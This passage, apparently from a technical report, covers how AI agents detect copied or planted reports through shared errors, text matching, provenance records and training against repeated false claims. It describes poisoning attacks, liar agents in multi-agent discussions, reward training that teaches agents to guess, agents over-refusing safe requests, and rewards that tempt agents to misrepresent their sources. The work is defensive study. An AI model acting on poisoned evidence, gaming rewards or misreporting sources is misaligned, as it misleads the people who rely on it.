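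Hindsight also makes the right check look more obvious than it was. The consultants who compared Madoff's confirmations with DTC's records already knew that he was a fraud, while the examiners were mainly looking for a different offence, trading ahead of customers' orders. Still, the gap was almost 400 to one, and the examiners could have found it just by requesting DTC's figures and comparing them with papers they already had.

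## Methods for detecting that reports share an origin

The consultants who reviewed Madoff's trades could compare them with an outside record. An agent that has only a set of pages can still look for signs that the pages share an origin. Bara proved that the text alone can't always settle this, but an agent can also check other evidence, such as who registered a website and when.

### Shared mistakes

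A teacher who finds the same right answers in two exam papers learns little from them. If the papers share the same odd wrong answers, one student probably copied. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this idea into a calculation. Their example lists where five computer scientists worked, according to several sources. Here are three of the sources:

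| Researcher | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | MIT | MIT |
| DeWitt | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Carey | UC Irvine | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Washington | Washington |

Source A is right about all five researchers. B and C agree on two true answers and three false ones, while A and B share only the two true answers. A majority vote would be wrong about three of the researchers.

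Let $k_t$ be the number of true values that two sources share, $k_f$ the number of false values they share, and $k_d$ the number of facts on which they differ. The odds that one copied from the other are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon+c\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{k_t}\left(\frac{cn+\varepsilon-c\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k_f}(1-c)^{k_d} .$$

Here α is the prior probability of copying, ε is the error rate of a source that does its own work, *n* is the number of possible false values for each fact, and *c* is the share of a copier's values that it copies. With the settings the researchers used for real data (α = 0.2, ε = 0.2, *n* = 100 and *c* = 0.8), each shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared false value multiplies them by 400, and each difference divides them by 5. Copying is then practically certain between B and C and has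 a probability of 0.3% between A and B.

A shared error is strong evidence of copying here because there are a hundred possible false values, and independent sources are unlikely to choose the same one. With only two possible false values, the factor drops from 400 to about 8. Agreement that the glove supplier holds a certificate is therefore weak evidence of copying, while the same misspelling of the issuer's name on three pages is strong evidence. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that copying from an accurate source leaves few mistakes of this kind. Copying from a careful liar also leaves few.

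### Estimating accuracy, copying and truth together

The calculation requires knowing which values are false, which is what the agent wants to find out. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava deal with this by repeating four steps:

1. Start by assuming that all the sources are equally accurate.
2. Estimate the probability of copying for each pair of sources.
3. Add up the support for each value. A source with accuracy *A* gets a weight of $\ln[nA/(1-A)]$, reduced by the probability that it copied the value.
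4. Re-estimate each source's accuracy as the average probability that its values are true, then return to step 2 until the accuracies settle.

The three sources in the table are too few for this to work. Even if the program correctly treated C as a copy of B, it would count B as one vote and C as about a fifth of one, so their answer would still beat A's. The original example has two more sources, one that mostly agrees with A and another that copies B with extra errors. With all five, the program had every affiliation right by the fourth round. Its final accuracy estimates were 97% for A and 40% for B and C.

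Earlier methods estimated sources' accuracy without checking for copying. They rated sources higher when their claims had support, then gave those sources' claims more weight, so a group of copies could raise its own rating. One such method, TruthFinder, accepted all of B's answers. In simulations with many copiers, methods of this kind did worse than a plain majority vote.

The researchers also tried their program on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for computer science books. For 100 books that they checked against the covers, a majority vote was right 71% of the time. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and estimating the shops' accuracy as well raised it to 87%. When only the ten most-copied shops voted, the result was right 58% of the time, so being copied often is a poor sign of reliability.

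They then simulated falsification of a single fact, with 25 other sources, five of them independent. Even 1,000 falsifiers failed if they copied everything from one another, but six succeeded if they copied only half their values and filled in the rest at random. Four were enough if the falsifier they copied from was accurate about everything else. Changing five facts this last way took more than 700 falsifiers, but the glove supplier needs to change only one.

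The loop also has trouble when the copies are in the majority. If it took all of B's and C's answers as true, the pair would have no shared errors, and the probability of copying would be only 38%. The 2009 program tries to avoid this by allowing each value to be either true or false in its first round. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, studied the problem using 13 AI agents built on five language models. Six of the agents used Llama 3.2 and were right less than half the time on a general-knowledge test. A majority vote of all 13 was right 62% of the time. A classical method that learns which agents to trust from their agreement was right only 50% of the time, because it almost always chose the Llama agents' answers. Counting agents with the same underlying model as roughly one vote gave 72%.

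In another test, Berti-Equille added fake agents that all gave the same wrong answer. The shared-mistakes method marked that answer as correct and got about 46% of the questions right. A method that discounted unusually frequent agreement, whether on right or wrong answers, got about 72%. When the fake agents openly shared an underlying model, discounting agreement between agents with the same model got about 86%.

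Discounting a group also loses good evidence when the group is right. Adding ten slightly altered copies of the best agent raised the majority vote from 61% to 81%, while the discounted vote stayed near 71%. Berti-Equille found no statistic that could distinguish a good group from a bad one without some known answers. With 20 known answers, choosing the best agent worked better than discounting. The clinic's agent could similarly compare 20 other entries in the business directory with the issuer's register. That would expose a carelessly kept directory, though probably not one with a single planted entry.

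### Matching copies and rewrites

News articles rarely present their facts as structured data, so a detector has to compare their text. *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, whose experiment on repeated reports was described earlier, also measured how well this works. The researchers split the start of each article into overlapping five-word sequences. They linked two articles from different outlets if at least about 60% of the distinct sequences in the pair appeared in both.

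This linked 18.9% of 200,000 English articles to another outlet. The true share of copies is probably higher, because many articles' counterparts were missing from the sample. A link is not evidence of deception. Among 150 linked pairs that the researchers classified, the most common explanations were a shared news-agency story (52 pairs) and a shared owner (40). Another 27 were false matches caused by standard text such as login pages. In *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable archive of 1.3 billion news articles, identical text appearing across outlets at the same time can also mark either a covert campaign or ordinary syndication.

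The detector recognised 92% of reprints after the researchers removed the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text. But when three language models each paraphrased 200 articles, it recognised none of the 600 paraphrases.

To catch rewrites, the researchers compared names, dates, amounts and quotations instead of phrasing. If *E* is the set of such items in a report, the novelty of a later report *r* compared with an earlier one *o* is

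$$N(r\mid o)=\frac{|E(r)\setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|} ,$$

which is the share of items in *r* that *o* doesn't contain. A score below 0.4 marks the later report as a copy. If the trade article about the gloves has eight items and six of them are on the supplier's website, its novelty is 2/8, or 0.25, and the test flags it. A journalist who had visited the factory would probably mention people, dates and measurements that the website lacks.

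| Later report | Flagged as a copy |
|---|---|
| Plain rewrite by the model phi4 | 91% |
| phi4 rewrite with invented details | 74% |
| Natural article from the same source | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 1% |

The test misses most natural articles from a shared source because journalists who rework a press release usually add facts of their own. A threshold of 0.5 would catch 30% of them but also flag 5% of independent reports. The glove supplier could therefore get past the test by hiring a writer, or inventing an inspector and a few quotations. The score also does not measure what a report says about the names in it, so an article denying the supplier's claim could count as a copy of one that supports it.

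### Showing a judge one report per chain

A detector can protect a language model even if the model ignores warnings about copies. The filter in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* goes through reports in order of publication and adds each to the chain of the first earlier report it matches. A report that matches nothing starts a new chain. The model judging the claim then receives only the earliest report from each chain.

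The researchers tested the filter by inserting true and false claims into 15,084 real articles. In the copying and rewriting attacks, a false claim appeared in an original article and at least ten versions of that article. In the collusion attack, it appeared in two independently written articles. The table shows how often phi4 accepted the claims.

| Claims | All reports shown | One report per chain |
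|---|---|---|
| False, copied | 57% | 9% |
| False, rewritten | 67% | 14% |
| False, rewritten with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| False, from colluding sources | 62% | 61% |
| True | 51% | 49% |

The result for copies is partly circular. The researchers had used the same text detector to find the real copied articles that carried these claims, so it was almost certain to link them again. In an earlier simulation, which assumed the 92% detection rate for edited reprints, phi4 still accepted 33% of copied lies. The results for rewrites don't have this problem, because the researchers generated those texts separately.

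The filter reduced the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points and the share that Llama 3.2 accepted by ten points, from 34% to 24%. Llama's drop was larger because it had relied more on repetition, and the filter removed copies that had led it to accept true claims. The loss may be small for ordinary question answering. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), giving models up to five copies of a document hardly ever made their answers more accurate.

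Even a good detector can fail against many copies. If it recognises each of ten copies with probability 0.92, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one is

$$1-0.92^{10}=0.57 .$$

A copy that the filter misses looks like a second source. In the simulation, a rule that accepted any claim with two apparent sources let in 57% of copied lies and rejected every true claim with only one source. Giving the filtered reports to a judge is safer than counting them.

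A detector's misses may not be independent in practice, which can help the defender. The researchers had phi4 rewrite 20 articles ten times each, and the novelty test missed 6% of the rewrites. If the misses had been independent, at least one rewrite would have got through for 46% of the articles. The actual figure was only 15%, because the misses were concentrated in a few articles. An attacker who can run the detector could publish only the versions that pass.

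### Signs of coordination outside the text

The filter did nothing against collusion because the two articles were not copies. To connect such sources, an agent has to look at how they are run. As with shared mistakes, a shared trait is informative if unrelated sites seldom have it in common. Suppose that half of all pairs of sites with one operator use the same advertising account, and that only one unrelated pair in 10,000 does. Finding a shared account multiplies the odds of a common operator by 5,000, while finding separate accounts only halves them. A careful operator will use separate accounts anyway, which makes them even weaker evidence of independence.

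Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration*, searched the code of nearly a million popular websites for Google advertising and analytics identifiers. They found 2,369 groups of sites whose shared identifiers suggested a common operator, and most of these groups were pairs. Some much larger groups turned out to be unrelated customers of companies that manage advertising for others. The researchers excluded those companies and kept only the strongest 5% of the remaining links.

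Registration and hosting records can expose a network even if a language model has rewritten every article. Hounsel, Holland and colleagues stress in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features* (2020) that these records exist before a site publishes anything. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a Russian network that set up more than 300 sites in 2025, many posing as local news outlets. Its operators registered 35 American-themed sites in one day. Most of these used Cloudflare, a service that hides where a site is hosted, but Recorded Future traced them to one server. Several other sites still carried the name "The World Times", which came with their design template.

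Leftovers like that name are also shared mistakes. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that one group had left its AI prompts visible in its sites' code. But operators can fix such mistakes once someone publicises them. Technical links are also getting scarcer. Indicator, a publication for online investigators, notes that shops on platforms like Shopify have fewer distinctive features and that Google has changed how its analytics identifiers work. A shared platform or block of internet addresses is weak evidence of a shared origin, and an agent that relied on it would reject many honest small businesses.

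Publication times can reveal connections that no single page shows. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric, 2025) followed stories across 4,076 news sites for 18 months. A program used the order in which sites published each story to infer who was copying whom, and it picked out a cluster of 338 sites that appeared to be local newspapers, with names like southindynews.com. Registration records showed that all of them had used the same registrar, and the researchers identified a single owner, Metric Media. The shared registrar alone would not have proved common ownership, since it has many other customers. The method needs a long history of stories, so it wouldn't work on four new pages about gloves.

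Timing can be misleading evidence of a shared origin. Honest outlets publish at the same time when news breaks, and an honest supplier's product launch will produce a burst of pages. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) therefore accounts for the popularity of the shared material and combines several indicators that might not look suspicious individually. Planters can also falsify dates. A researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Inside the Fake Copyright Racket Silencing News Outlets* (2026) calls it "almost trivial" to set up a website and backdate it. A detector that keeps the earliest report in each chain could therefore keep a backdated forgery and discard the original.

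Links between sites can also suggest a shared origin. *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs* (2025) found groups within the Pravda network whose sites nearly all linked to one another. The glove supplier could avoid detection by this method by leaving its pages unlinked, as in Chen and colleagues' synthetic consensus.

These signals work best for detecting one operator who runs many sites. They may not expose the colluding glove distributor, whose catalogue may be accurate about every other product. An agent can still consider what the distributor gains from the sale. If the distributor earns a commission on every box, its claim about the certificate deserves little weight, even without proof of an agreement.

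## What provenance records prove

An agent has less to guess if a report comes with a record of where it came from, when it was made and how it has been changed since. Suppose the glove supplier sends the clinic a scan of its certificate. The agent can ask who issued the scan, when it existed, whether anyone has altered it, and whether its contents are true. These questions need separate answers. A dishonest supplier could photograph a forged certificate and sign the photo, so a valid signature on an unaltered file doesn't show that the certificate is genuine.

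| Record | Who issued it? | When did it exist? | Has anyone altered it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Holder of a key | Only with a trusted time stamp | Yes, detects changes | No |
| C2PA credential | Holder of a key | Only with a trusted time stamp | Yes, detects changes | No |
| Domain registration | Seldom, as owners are often hidden | Start of the registration | No | No |
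| Certificate log | Only that someone controlled the domain | Date of the certificate | Only for the log itself | No |
| Web archive | Only the web address | Date of the saved copy | By comparing copies | No |
| Company register | People named in the filing | Date of the filing | Partly | Mostly not |

### Signatures and content credentials

To sign a file, a program reduces it to a short fingerprint called a hash. It then combines the hash with a private key, which only the signer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed.

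A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. To learn who that was, the agent needs a reliable source for the public key. If it takes the certificate issuer's key from the supplier's website, it repeats the mistake of Peregrine's auditor, who let the client supply the bank's address. Even a correctly identified signer may be dishonest. The backdoored XZ Utils releases had valid signatures from Jia Tan, who really had published them.

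The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for signing images, video and documents. Its "Content Credentials" record where a file came from, for example whether a person or an AI system made it, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). A camera can sign a photo when it takes it, and editing software can add a signed entry for each change. The *C2PA FAQs* from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explain that software reading a credential extracts the signed information and detects tampering. It doesn't analyse the picture itself, and it can't distinguish a malicious edit from an innocent one.

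In September 2025 Adam Horshack, a photographer, got a Nikon Z6 III to sign pictures it hadn't taken. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, he copied a raw file from another camera onto the memory card and used the multiple-exposure function to combine it with a black image. The Nikon signed the result as its own photo. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he later obtained a valid credential for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. He didn't have to break the cryptography, because the camera's signatures were genuine.

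Revoking a certificate protects only people whose software checks for revocation. Nikon suspended the service and revoked all its certificates, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But heise online's *Photo news* reports that some other checking websites went on accepting the images.

C2PA (2025) states that a credential shows only that the provenance data is well formed and free from tampering, not that it is true. It also states that the history can be incomplete, because someone may edit a file without updating the record. Most honest web pages have no credential, so an agent that required one would reject nearly every small supplier.

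### Dates from domains, certificates and archives

Since a planter can backdate a page, an agent should look for a date that somebody else recorded.

Domain registries publish the date on which a web address was registered. If the directory that lists the glove supplier claims to have operated since 2009 but its domain was registered last month, the discrepancy needs explaining, though an honest directory may have moved to a new domain. An old date is less informative, because a domain sold before its registration lapses keeps its original date, and such domains are regularly traded. In 2024, for example, new owners revived The Unofficial Apple Weblog, a technology site that had closed in 2015, and used the site's original domain to publish machine-written articles under the names of its former staff.

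Certificate logs offer another date. A website needs a certificate to make encrypted connections, and the makers of the major browsers expect certificate authorities to enter each certificate in public logs. A log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, so the value at the top depends on every entry. The log's operator signs and publishes that value. If the operator later changed an old entry, the top value would change, and anyone who had kept the earlier value could notice. Proving that a certificate is in a log of *n* entries takes about $\log_2 n$ hashes, or 30 for a billion entries.

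A certificate log can show that a supposedly established site got its first certificate last week. It doesn't record what the site published, and it can't show whether the owner is honest, because most certificates require only proof of control over the domain. In 2017 Vincent Lynch of The SSL Store, a certificate seller, estimated that one free certificate authority had issued more than 14,000 certificates to phishing sites with "PayPal" in their addresses. All of those sites could have passed a check for a valid, logged certificate.

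Web archives give the agent more useful evidence because they save the page itself. A 2022 copy that shows the supplier's certificate number is good evidence that the page included the number by then. But anyone can ask a public archive to save a page, so a planter can have false pages archived as soon as they go online.

An archive can also display a page differently from how it was saved. A web page consists of many files, and the archive may have saved them at different times or missed some. Ada Lerner, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner showed in 2017 that this let outsiders change how old pages appeared in the Wayback Machine, the largest public archive. If a saved page loaded code from a domain that was now for sale, an attacker could buy the domain and supply new code that changed what readers saw without changing the stored text. An agent can reduce this risk by reading the saved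 file without running its code and by checking the capture date of each part it relies on.

### Companies House before and after identity checks

The United Kingdom's company register, kept by the government agency Companies House, shows how much the meaning of an official record can change. Anyone can search it for a company's directors, address and accounts, which the company supplies itself.

Companies House told users in guidance last updated in November 2023 that it checked whether documents were complete and signed, but had no legal power to verify their contents. Louise Smyth, then its chief executive, said in City A.M.'s *Accuracy of Companies House data questioned by reporting firm* that it accepted information "without checking that people are who they say they are". But according to *Getting Companies House in order*, by the consumer group Which?, many of the more than 1,400 members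 it surveyed did not know that the information was unverified. An agent could easily make the same mistake and assume that information on a government website has been verified.

Since March 2024 the registrar has had powers to remove false information. Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) counts 151,000 registered office addresses and 22,900 documents removed by the end of March 2026. Identity checks became compulsory on 18 November 2025. A director proves who they are with a document such as a passport, online or through an authorised firm, and receives a personal code to link that identity to each company they direct. Nobody can form a company until its directors have done this. People who control a company without directing it have 14 days from its formation to do the same.

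Existing directors had a year to verify their identities. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) reports that Companies House sent 983,000 non-compliance letters between November 2025 and May 2026. By November 2026, about 90% of live companies had complied, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). The register shows who has been verified but does not yet note who missed the deadline, so an AI agent that finds no verified status can't tell whether a director is late or invented.

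The new check establishes that a real person has accepted a role in the company, which gives the clinic somebody to pursue if it is defrauded. The check doesn't establish that the company makes gloves or that its accounts are accurate. The progress report describes five companies with no genuine business that filed false accounts, some of them forged, showing turnovers of up to £642 million. They named reputable accountants as their auditors without the accountants' knowledge. Verifying the directors' passports would not have exposed this, but a call to the supposed auditors would have.

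An identity check also doesn't guarantee that the right person made an entry. Companies House says in *WebFiling issue* that it learned on 13 March 2026 that a logged-in user could potentially change another company's details. The flaw dated from a system update in October 2025, and there was no evidence at that stage that anyone had used it, according to the Chartered Governance Institute's *Companies House WebFiling security issue*. The flaw was therefore already present when the identity checks began. Separate checks on the people who file documents had been due by spring 2026, but the law firm Knights reports in *Companies House extends the deadline for compulsory ID checks* that they have been delayed until at least November.

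A fraudster can also register a company with a similar name without changing the real company's entry. 1st Formations' *Companies House publishes first Strategic Intelligence Assessment* lists such clones among the threats Companies House has identified. The agent should compare the company number with the one in the certificate issuer's register, since two companies can have similar names but not the same number.

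### Why age and cost matter

A liar can write new pages in minutes but can't create an old third-party record on demand. However, age is strong evidence only while few fakes have it. Suppose 80% of genuine trade magazines and 5% of fake ones have domains more than five years old. An old domain then has a likelihood ratio of 16 in favour of the magazine being genuine. If fraudsters start buying old domains and the 5% rises to 40%, the ratio falls to 2.

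Planning ahead isn't expensive either. At around $10 a year each, keeping four domains for five years costs about $200, and the clinic's order is worth $5,000. Knowing years in advance which names will be useful is harder, but a supplier can buy them from someone who keeps a stock. British courts shut down three linked firms that had helped register more than 11,000 companies, mainly for clients in China, and had created the false impression that the companies were genuine British businesses.

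The agent most needs to date the statement itself, because a ten-year-old domain may carry an article written yesterday. The record is even stronger evidence if it predates any motive to deceive. If the supplier only began selling to hospitals in 2025, a hospital's 2021 inspection report on the factory is unlikely to be part of a scheme to win their orders. It still could be, since some deceivers prepare far in advance, as Jia Tan did for two years. An old record may also be out of date, so the agent would still have to check whether the certificate is valid today.

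### How provenance gets lost between agents

A careful check is wasted if its result doesn't reach whoever makes the decision. The clinic might use one agent to research suppliers, another to summarise the findings and a third to approve orders. If the first writes "the supplier claims to be certified, but nobody has checked" and the second shortens this to "certified supplier", the third has no reason to question the order.

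In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) measured the effect of this kind of loss on 11 models. The models decided whether to approve 40 actions that were acceptable only with proper authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to company data. A note either attributed the authorisation to another agent and marked it as unverified, stated it as a bare fact, or marked it as verified. The table gives approval rates for five of the models.

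| Model | No claim of authorisation | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The models treated an unverified claim almost the same as a verified one. Qwen2.5-3B barely responded to the warning and approved nearly everything once the note mentioned authorisation.

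The bare version also dropped the name of the agent that had made the claim, which may explain part of the effect. Another test, using harmful requests from an existing benchmark, removed only the label "unverified" from the note and kept the words "a supervisor reports". Average approval rose from 22.5% to 29.8%, a much smaller change, though a model should refuse many of those requests anyway.

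The label can disappear without an attack on the system. Five models writing summaries dropped the unverified status entirely in 10% to 13% of cases, mostly because of the smallest model. Compressing notes for storage in memory dropped it far more often, in 36% to 90% of cases. When Hu chained a summariser, a memory and an approving model, approval of the risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81%.

With the label in place, the approving models also refused 68% of routine, safe requests on average, and after the chain removed it they refused none. The label seems to have made them cautious about everything instead of helping them tell good requests from bad ones.

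Even with a better summariser, which preserved the warning's wording 98% of the time but often moved it to the end, away from the claim, the approving models still accepted 43% to 48% of the risky actions. Instructing models to require verified authorisation fixed the problem in two of them, made it worse in a third and led a fourth to reject many legitimate requests. Most of the models were small and none was nearly as capable as today's best, so stronger ones may handle such notes better.

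A false claim can also keep circulating after its source is gone. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents different parts of a story in which characters move an object from place to place. No agent knew the whole story, but together they could work out where the object ended up. Across 120 stories and three models, a majority found the right place in 72.5% of runs when every agent was honest. When one of the two witnesses to the final move lied, a majority of the other four agents found it in only 14.2% of runs.

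The drop overstates how often agents were fooled, because they could also answer "unknown", which is sensible when two witnesses contradict each other. But about half of the failed runs ended with a majority for the false location.

In a version with GPT-5.5, the liar made one false statement and left before the discussion. The remaining agents found the right place in 31% of runs. When the same agent left without telling them anything, they found it in 77.5%, so they had enough evidence without its help. In the runs with the false statement, 273 honest agents were still referring to it by the last round, and 197 of them accepted it.

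Adding reviewers made the groups more cautious but no more accurate. Three observers who had seen none of the events read the finished discussions and reached a correct majority in 32 runs, compared with the participants' 31. They reached a false majority in 18 runs, compared with 51. A reviewing agent that reads only the other agents' notes might therefore stop some of the clinic's bad orders, but it adds no evidence about the certificate. (The models in this study ran with little or no reasoning, which may have made them easier to mislead.)

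### What an agent should record

Hu recommends storing a claim's status as a separate piece of data attached to that claim, so that no model can lose it while rewriting prose. For the gloves, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The supplier holds a valid certificate for the factory that makes these gloves |
| Origin | The supplier's website; no separate origin found for the article, review or directory entry |
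| Path | Website, trade article, research agent's notes, summary, with a saved copy of each |
| Checks made | Company register: company exists and its director has verified status |
| Checks not made | Issuer's register; direct reply from the issuer; laboratory test |
| Status | Unverified |

The list of checks not made is the easiest part to leave out of a summary, because summaries usually cover what somebody found. The approving agent needs that list to see that verifying a director is no substitute for verifying a certificate. However confident the summary sounds, the ordering software should read the status directly and hold the order until the status changes.

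Recording the path lets an agent undo a mistake. If the trade article turns out to be fake, the agent can find and withdraw every note that relied on it. The agents in Yan and colleagues' experiment had no way to do this.

Hu did not build or test such a system, and it would have weaknesses. A model might record a certificate as verified after finding a copy of it. To prevent this, only the program that queries the issuer's register should be able to change the status, and it should save the issuer's answer with it. Signing each entry would show which program wrote it and whether anyone had changed it, but the program could still have queried a fake register.

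## Training and testing agents to verify claims

Ordering software that reads a status field can hold up a bad order, but it can't make an agent look for the issuer's register. Developers can try to train agents to do this. Many search agents learn by reinforcement, in which the model attempts a question many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more frequent. The agent learns whatever the program rewards, and the program often scores only the final answer.

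### What a reward for right answers teaches

*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) measured how agents with this training handle repetition. It used 1,114 questions that take several steps to answer from a copy of Wikipedia, and left the passage stating each correct answer where the agents could find it. It then added as many as eight paraphrased passages, called echoes, that asserted the same false answer.

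Eight echoes overturned 61% of the answers that Qwen2.5-7B had previously got right. They overturned 66% for Search-R1, an open search agent that other researchers had trained from the same model. A 32B model did no better than the 7B one.

Training also made the model less likely to abstain when it lacked evidence. When the researchers deleted the evidence for an answer, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of the questions. After 100 steps of training with Search-R1's method, it abstained on only 3% to 14%. The reward was zero for both wrong answers and abstentions, so guessing could raise the reward but never lower it.

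The agents' main weakness was stopping their search too soon. When they had found the passage with the real answer, eight echoes misled them on 25% to 34% of questions, about as often as one echo did. When they hadn't found it, eight echoes misled them on 70% to 85%. The echoes filled the top search results, so the agents reached the real passage in fewer runs. Stronger models may fail differently. In the results-page experiment described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol usually opened the right document and still chose the wrong answer.

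*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) warns that an agent rewarded for correct answers may earn the reward by guessing from memory when the training documents lack the answer. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) therefore adds a reward for citing and connecting the evidence. But the cited sources can share an origin. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had all passed the service's own correctness check. In 33.2% of them, several of the cited web addresses led back to one origin.

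### Training an agent to search past the copies

Yang and colleagues then trained agents in altered versions of Wikipedia. In some versions they added copies of the original passage, or echoes of either the true or the false answer, none of which should change the agent's answer. True and false echoes had the same wording apart from the answer. In other versions they edited the original passage so that the right answer changed, or deleted it so that the agent should abstain.

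Small models rarely search past the first sources that repeat a claim, so at first there was little good behaviour to reward. The researchers therefore gave a larger model a note naming the articles that led to the answer, recorded its searches, removed the note, and trained the small model to imitate the searches. They then trained the small model with reinforcement learning.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained | Rewarded for right answers | EchoSpec |
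|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers overturned by eight echoes | 58.8% | 67.7% | 28.9% |
| Original passage found among eight echoes | 7.1% | 15.9% | 25.8% |
| Questions answered correctly with eight echoes | 5.5% | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| Abstains when the evidence is missing | 49.2% | 1.4% | 37.6% |

Training halved the number of overturned answers, but the trained agent still answered only a sixth of the questions correctly when it faced eight echoes. It also abstained on 27.8% of questions whose evidence was intact, only ten percentage points less often than when the evidence was missing. TrustRAG, an existing filter that removes clusters of suspicious passages, did better than the training against eight echoes (22.8% of answers overturned) but worse against three (41.7%, compared with 23.9% for the training). When the training and the filter were combined, eight echoes overturned 12.8% of answers.

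The agents also never encountered a forged original in training. When the researchers edited the original passage, they rewarded agents for believing the edited version, which makes sense for a reference work that somebody has updated. This gap matters to the clinic because, if the glove supplier built a fake register, an agent with this training might look beyond the reviews and the trade article, find the register and trust it.

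### Training a model to count origins

In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to use a record of which reports came from earlier ones. Each prompt gave the sources' past accuracy and marked every report as either a new observation or one passed on from an earlier report. A formula gave the correct probability for each case.

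The ordinary way to train on such data is to reward the correct probability case by case. Huang and colleagues also compared related cases. Let $z(h)$ be the model's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) after a set of reports $h$, and let $\Delta_e$ be the correct change for a new observation $e$. Adding a copy $c$ should satisfy

$$z(h+c)=z(h), \qquad z(h+c+e)-z(h+c)=\Delta_e .$$

A copy should change nothing, and a new observation should count just as much after the copy as it would have before.

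Both models were trained on 4,000 sets of cases. After eight repetitions of one observation, the Qwen model with ordinary training had drifted by an average of 1.01 in log-odds, enough to turn 50% into 73%. The model trained with the added comparisons drifted by 0.09, which turns 50% into 52%, but it still responded to new reports. When two prompts differed only in whether a report was new or passed on, its answers differed by 78% of the correct amount, compared with about 3% for the ordinary model. Some of the gain may come from exposure, since the second model was trained on 13 versions of each case instead of seven.

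The record of origins was always correct in this experiment. A model that has learned to give full weight to anything marked as a new observation would be easy to deceive if the supplier could add that mark.

A developer could instead reward an agent for tracing the origins of its sources. The Tencent study trained a small model to grade answers from 1 to 7, partly on whether the cited sources had separate origins and whether the answer dealt with conflicts between them. Training another model with these grades as the reward raised its average score, as given by an independent judge, from 2.83 to 4.19. The retrieved pages were the same before and after training, so the improvement came from how the model used them.

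However, the grade measures how an answer uses evidence, not whether it is true, and four planted pages with no visible connection could be counted as four origins. The grade also gives agents an incentive to misrepresent their sources. If all the pages an agent retrieved share one origin, no truthful answer can score above 3, but an answer that presents the pages as independent might. The researchers therefore examined such questions separately.

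Training on probabilities can carry over to new tasks. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to simulated users, whose tastes the models had to infer from five rounds of choices. Some models trained on the flights the users actually chose, while others trained on the guesses of a program that calculated the best prediction from the choices so far and was often wrong in the early rounds.

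| Gemma 2 9B | Untrained | Trained on right answers | Trained on the program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, after five rounds | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The models trained only on flights, so the gains in the other two rows are transfer. Training on the guesses probably worked better than training on the right answers because the guesses reflected what anyone could have known at that point. For the gloves, this suggests training an agent to say 78% after three agreeing pages, even when the certificate turns out to exist. The simulated users never tried to deceive anyone, so it is unclear whether the lesson would hold against deliberate deception.

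### A reward that blanket rejection cannot win

Suppose a developer trains an agent on a set of claims of which 95% are planted and false and 5% are honest and true. An agent that rejects every claim would score 95%, while one that investigates and judges nine out of ten claims of each kind correctly would score 90%. Training would favour the first agent, even though it would reject every true claim from an honest supplier.

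Tests that contain only attacks can reward a model for rejecting documents indiscriminately. In Schlichtkrull's experiment, four Llama models passed on fewer documents when given a critical note about the source, with rates falling to between 0% and 1.7%. Every document was an attack, so a model that discarded anything with a critical note attached would have scored perfectly.

With equal numbers of true and false claims, rejecting every claim scores 50% and the investigator still scores 90%. But the agent may then come to expect that half of all suppliers lie. If it starts with a 50% probability that a supplier is honest, a warning sign with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 lowers that to 20%. If 95% of the clinic's suppliers are honest, the same sign should lower the probability only to 83%. The developer can vary the share of true claims during training and tell the agent the share each time.

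Scoring a stated probability gives the agent a reason to report its doubts. The Brier score charges $(p-x)^2$, where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the evidence supports a probability of *q*, the average charge is

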